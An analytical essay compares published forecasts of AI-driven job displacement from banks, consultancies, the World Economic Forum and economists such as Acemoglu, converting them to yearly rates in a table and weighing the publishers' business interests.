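The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* bases its estimate on a survey of more than 1,000 employers, with over 14 million workers between them, about how they expected jobs to change by 2030. It scales up their answers to estimate that 92 million jobs will be displaced and 170 million created, a net gain of 78 million.

The World Economic Forum's total of 92 million displaced jobs reflects AI and automation along with other changes, including ageing populations, the move to green energy and slower economic growth. The AI Journal attributes the whole total to AI and automation. For AI and information processing alone, the Forum estimated 9 million jobs displaced and 11 million created. That is 1.8 million displaced jobs a year, against 4.8 million in JP Morgan's scenario.

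Employers know their own hiring plans better than outside economists do, but few have firm plans for 2030. They can't report jobs at companies that don't exist yet, and they are unlikely to predict that a competitor will put them out of business. They also answered in 2024, when AI agents could do far less than they can now, so the 9 million figure may well be out of date.

Narrower surveys have the advantage that respondents know the work. Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial data company's research arm, estimates that AI puts up to 200,000 jobs at the world's banks at risk within three to five years, according to the Miami Herald's *Jamie Dimon reveals AI impact on JPMorgan's hiring, headcount*. The article also cites Citi's finding that about 54% of banking roles have a high likelihood of displacement by AI. At JPMorgan alone, which has about 318,000 employees, 54% would be about 172,000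 people, nearly as many as Bloomberg Intelligence's upper estimate for the whole industry. Citi's figure therefore makes sense only as a measure of exposure to AI, although the newspaper describes it as likelihood of displacement.

Even a correct forecast of bank employment would be hard to confirm afterwards, because a bank that is already cutting costs will find it hard to say which of next year's departures were due to AI. Wells Fargo's workforce fell 24%, from 275,000 in 2019 to about 210,000 in September 2025, and much of that fall happened before generative AI was in wide use.

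Employers' plans also depend on AI projects that may not work. De Lima and colleagues found that companies in S&P Global's business surveys considered only 46% of the AI initiatives they had launched in the past year on track for a positive return within 12 months.

### JP Morgan's own earlier figures

JP Morgan has put several other numbers on the subject, and they don't form a series, because its staff produced them for different purposes.

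In an article based on its 2024 Mid-Year Outlook, Chase assumed that AI would replace 15% of American jobs over 20 years. Its strategists got this figure by halving the International Monetary Fund's estimate that AI could displace 30% of jobs in the United States. They estimated that AI might raise productivity by 17.5%, which seems to follow directly from the 15%, since a country that produces the same output with 85% of its workers has raised output per worker by 17.6% (1 ÷ 0.85). JP Morgan's strategists derived the productivity gain from an assumption about displaced workers, whereas Briggs derives the number of displaced workers from a productivity forecast.

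The 2024 assumption that AI would displace 15% of the 159 million American payroll jobs over 20 years comes to about 24 million jobs. The 2026 scenario happens to have the same total, but it covers the whole world and only five years. The implied pace of displacement in America has risen from 1.2 million jobs a year to 3.2 million.

The 2024 article forecast that AI capital spending would rise by a total of about $400 billion over five years, half of what the bank now estimates for 2026 alone. It also put the share of American companies that had adopted AI at about 4%, and said that adoption would have to reach at least 50% before the wider economy felt the effect on productivity. The strategists also warned that companies won't automate a job, even when they can, if doing so costs too much, and this applies to the later scenario as well.

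*Why AI might strain the economy before it booms* (Gupta, 2026) gives the other estimate, which the bank got by asking a large language model how AI would affect jobs. The model estimated that 3% to 6% of the 163 million people in the American workforce, or about 5 million to 10 million, would face displacement within one to three years, and another 10% to 15% over the next decade.

The language model's answer of 3% to 6% shouldn't count as a JP Morgan estimate, or really as an estimate at all. The article doesn't name the model or give any reasoning behind its answer. Language models learn from published text, so the answer is probably a blend of other people's forecasts, and a differently worded question might have produced a different one. Gupta presents the answer under the heading "The doomsday scenario" and goes on to argue that change will be gradual, so quoting it as the bank's view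 reverses the article's argument.

The 10 million to 25 million net losses in the bank's April analysis are no more a forecast than the language model's answer.

### The estimates side by side

Because the estimates cover anything from one year to 20, a yearly rate is the simplest way to compare them. Goldman's 9% converts as follows:

- 15 million displaced workers ÷ 0.09 = about 167 million workers in total
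- 15 million ÷ 10 years = 1.5 million displaced per year
- 1.5 million ÷ 167 million = 0.9% of workers per year

In the American version of JP Morgan's scenario, AI displaces 3.2 million jobs per year, which is 1.9% of the same 167 million workers and about twice Goldman's pace.

An empty cell in the table means the publisher gives no figure or assumption. The McKinsey rate is based on Gupta's workforce figure of 163 million.

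| Estimate | Population covered | Horizon | Gross or net | Displacement rate per year | Cost assumption | Adoption assumption | Jobs created |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JP Morgan, 2027 Outlook | Knowledge workers worldwide | 5 years | Gross | 1.3% | AI costs about half as much as the worker | Half of potential business spending on AI replaces labour | |
| The same, with two-thirds of losses in the US | US payroll jobs | 5 years | Gross | 2.0% | As above | As above | |
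| Goldman Sachs, 2026 | US workers | 10 years | Gross | 0.9%, or 1.2% with slower hiring | | Full adoption, raising productivity by 15% | Enough to reabsorb displaced workers |
| Ramírez and colleagues | US workers in declining occupations | About 10 years | Partly net | 0.7% (range 0.4% to 1.0%) | | Automation absorbs half of work hours by 2035 | More than automation replaces |
| World Economic Forum | Jobs worldwide, all causes | 5 years | Both | 1.6% | | | 170 million |
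| Bloomberg Intelligence | Jobs at global banks | 3 to 5 years | | | | | |
| Daron Acemoglu | US jobs | 5 years | Net | Less than 0.4% to 0.8% | | | |
| Chase, 2024 | US jobs | 20 years | Gross | 0.75% | | Companies automate half of vulnerable jobs | |
| Language model quoted by Gupta | US workforce | 1 to 3 years | | 1% to 6% | | | |

Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, said on the same Goldman Sachs podcast as Briggs and Thompson that he expects net job losses of less than 2% to 4% within five years.

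The rates in the table have different denominators, so the 1.3% and the 0.9% can't be compared directly. JP Morgan's 4.8 million jobs a year are 1.3% of 370 million knowledge workers but only about 0.13% of the 3.6 billion people employed. The World Economic Forum's survey gives a much smaller number of jobs for AI alone, although its overall rate of 1.6% looks higher than JP Morgan's.

Most of the estimates in the table leave out cost. Goldman's economists compared the value of exposed tasks with wages when they rated occupations in 2025, but only JP Morgan's estimate includes an explicit price for AI relative to a worker. That is the main advantage of a spending-based scenario, because readers can see how the result changes if AI costs more than assumed. The scenario also ties job losses to the revenue that data centres need, which the other methods leave out. Its weakness is that it starts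 from a sum of money and contains no information about tasks. A list of occupations can at least show which jobs might go first, whereas $1.2 trillion of spending could displace accountants or call-centre staff.

### Where the estimates really disagree

Many of the apparent conflicts between estimates come from different definitions. Goldman's estimates that AI exposes 300 million jobs and displaces 15 million Americans are consistent because they measure different things. McKinsey's figures of 57% of hours and 11 million workers are compatible for the same reason. Goldman and JP Morgan do disagree about the pace of displacement in the United States, mostly because of one assumption.

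If one-third of the scenario's displaced jobs were American, rather than two-thirds, the United States would lose 1.6 million jobs a year, close to Goldman's figure of 1.5 million, even though one bank started from data-centre revenue and the other from productivity. I would not read much into the match, since Goldman's figure changed by 40% in a year, but it suggests that the global total of 24 million is less unusual than the American total of 16 million.

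Goldman expects the same 15% productivity gain in other developed economies. If AI also displaced 9% of Japan's roughly 68 million workers over ten years, Japan would lose about 3 million jobs in the first five. If two-thirds of JP Morgan's 24 million displaced jobs were in the United States, only 8 million would be in all other countries combined, and Japan alone would account for more than a third of those. This is another reason to doubt the two-thirds share.

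Economists also disagree about how much AI will raise output. In its 2024 article, JP Morgan expected AI to add 8% to 9% to American GDP over a decade, compared with 15% for Goldman and 1% to 1.5% for Acemoglu. Dubach read 12 reports on AI from large banks, all drawing on the same academic papers, and found productivity estimates from 0.7% to 15% over ten years. If each 1% gain displaced 0.6% of workers, as in Goldman's estimate, JP Morgan's forecast would imply that about 5% of workers are displaced in ten years, and Acemoglu's less than 1%.

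Acemoglu nevertheless expects net job losses of up to a few percent within five years, because he doesn't accept that ratio. In his view, today's models are better at replacing people in routine office tasks than at making workers more productive. An employer can save money by replacing a customer-service agent with a slightly cheaper system, but the economy gains very little. He estimates that 8 million to 9 million Americans work in customer service and back-office jobs, which he considers the most vulnerable. JP Morgan's scenario displaces 16 million American jobs, nearly twice that number, so employers would also have to cut many jobs that he thinks AI can't yet do reliably.

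### Whether new jobs will make up for the losses

Briggs is confident that displaced workers will find new jobs. He says in the Goldman Sachs podcast that the American economy creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys 29 million, and that a 5% increase in job creation would be enough to reabsorb the displaced workers. That increase would add 1.5 million jobs a year, which equals the number of workers he expects to be displaced each year. At the pace of US displacement in JP Morgan's scenario, job creation would have to rise by about 11%.

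His evidence is historical. About 60% of American workers are in occupations that didn't exist in 1940, and Goldman attributes more than 85% of job growth since then to new technology. *McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces* (Catlin, 2026) reports that the consultancy's study similarly found the country will have more jobs in 2035 than today, though a different mix of them. Morgan Stanley also expects people to train for jobs that don't exist yet, according to Fortune's *Morgan Stanley predicts AI won’t let you retire early* (2026).

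Acemoglu objects that no law of economics makes job creation keep up with job destruction. He expects larger net losses over 10 to 15 years if companies keep investing mainly in AI that replaces workers. The historical record can't show whether he is right, because it covers technologies that people eventually found ways to work alongside. It also spans 80 years, compared with five in JP Morgan's scenario.

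Some of the new jobs already exist. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman counts 319,000 construction jobs tied to data centres, up from 216,000 in March and more than the 208,000 layoffs that companies have blamed on AI. But these jobs depend on companies continuing to build, and few dismissed accountants will become electricians. Evan Tylenda, a Goldman analyst, expects the demand for power to require about 500,000 more American workers by 2030, but thinks people displaced from knowledge industries may be poorly suited to the work. Gioino (2026) points out in *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says* that most of the new jobs McKinsey expects in healthcare and construction also can't be done from home.

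Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) estimates that AI reduced American job growth by about 16,000 a month over the previous year, after subtracting jobs gained where AI helps people do their work. That is 192,000 jobs a year, or 0.12% of payrolls. This estimate is net and JP Morgan's scenario is gross, so the gap between them would be smaller if both were measured the same way.

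The AI Journal cites a Stanford analysis that estimates 200,000 to 300,000 American jobs were displaced or never created because of AI in 2025. Employers announced only about 55,000 layoffs that they linked to AI that year. If both figures are roughly right, layoffs made up 18% to 27% of the total, which supports JP Morgan's view that much of the adjustment could come through unfilled roles.

### What the publishers sell

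Every institution behind these estimates earns money from business related to AI. Goldman collects advisory fees on the data-centre and energy deals it writes about, as Dubach notes, and Morgan Stanley sells funds that invest in companies expected to benefit from AI. Citi earns trading revenue from the move to electronic markets, which it says AI will speed up. In the 12 bank reports Dubach read, no bank advised clients to reduce their investments in AI. His blog is one person's reading, but one would expect this pattern from companies that sell investments.

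McKinsey and BCG advise companies on how to reorganise and retrain their staff. McKinsey's conclusion that the country may need its largest workforce transformation ever is good for that business, whether or not it is correct. The World Economic Forum depends on fees from large companies, including sellers of AI. Bloomberg Intelligence writes for clients in the financial industry, whose jobs it is forecasting.

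JP Morgan's financial interest is clearest in its February article. Another version, J.P. Morgan Private Bank's *The AI jobs disruption dilemma*, presents the language model's numbers, then suggests holding gold and structured notes (investments whose returns depend on a formula set by the issuer). According to the small print, the bank earns more in fees when clients' portfolios include strategies it manages itself.

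It is less obvious which way these interests would push an estimate of job losses. A large number makes it easier to believe that AI companies will earn enough to pay for their data centres, but it may also frighten clients and encourage governments to intervene, which would hurt the same investments. A bank therefore has reason to favour an estimate in which many jobs disappear slowly and enough new ones follow. Goldman's estimate fits that description rather well, but JP Morgan's American figure doesn't, since losing 2% of payrolls a year for five years would alarm most investors. This is some reason to think the strategists didn't choose the figure to please them.
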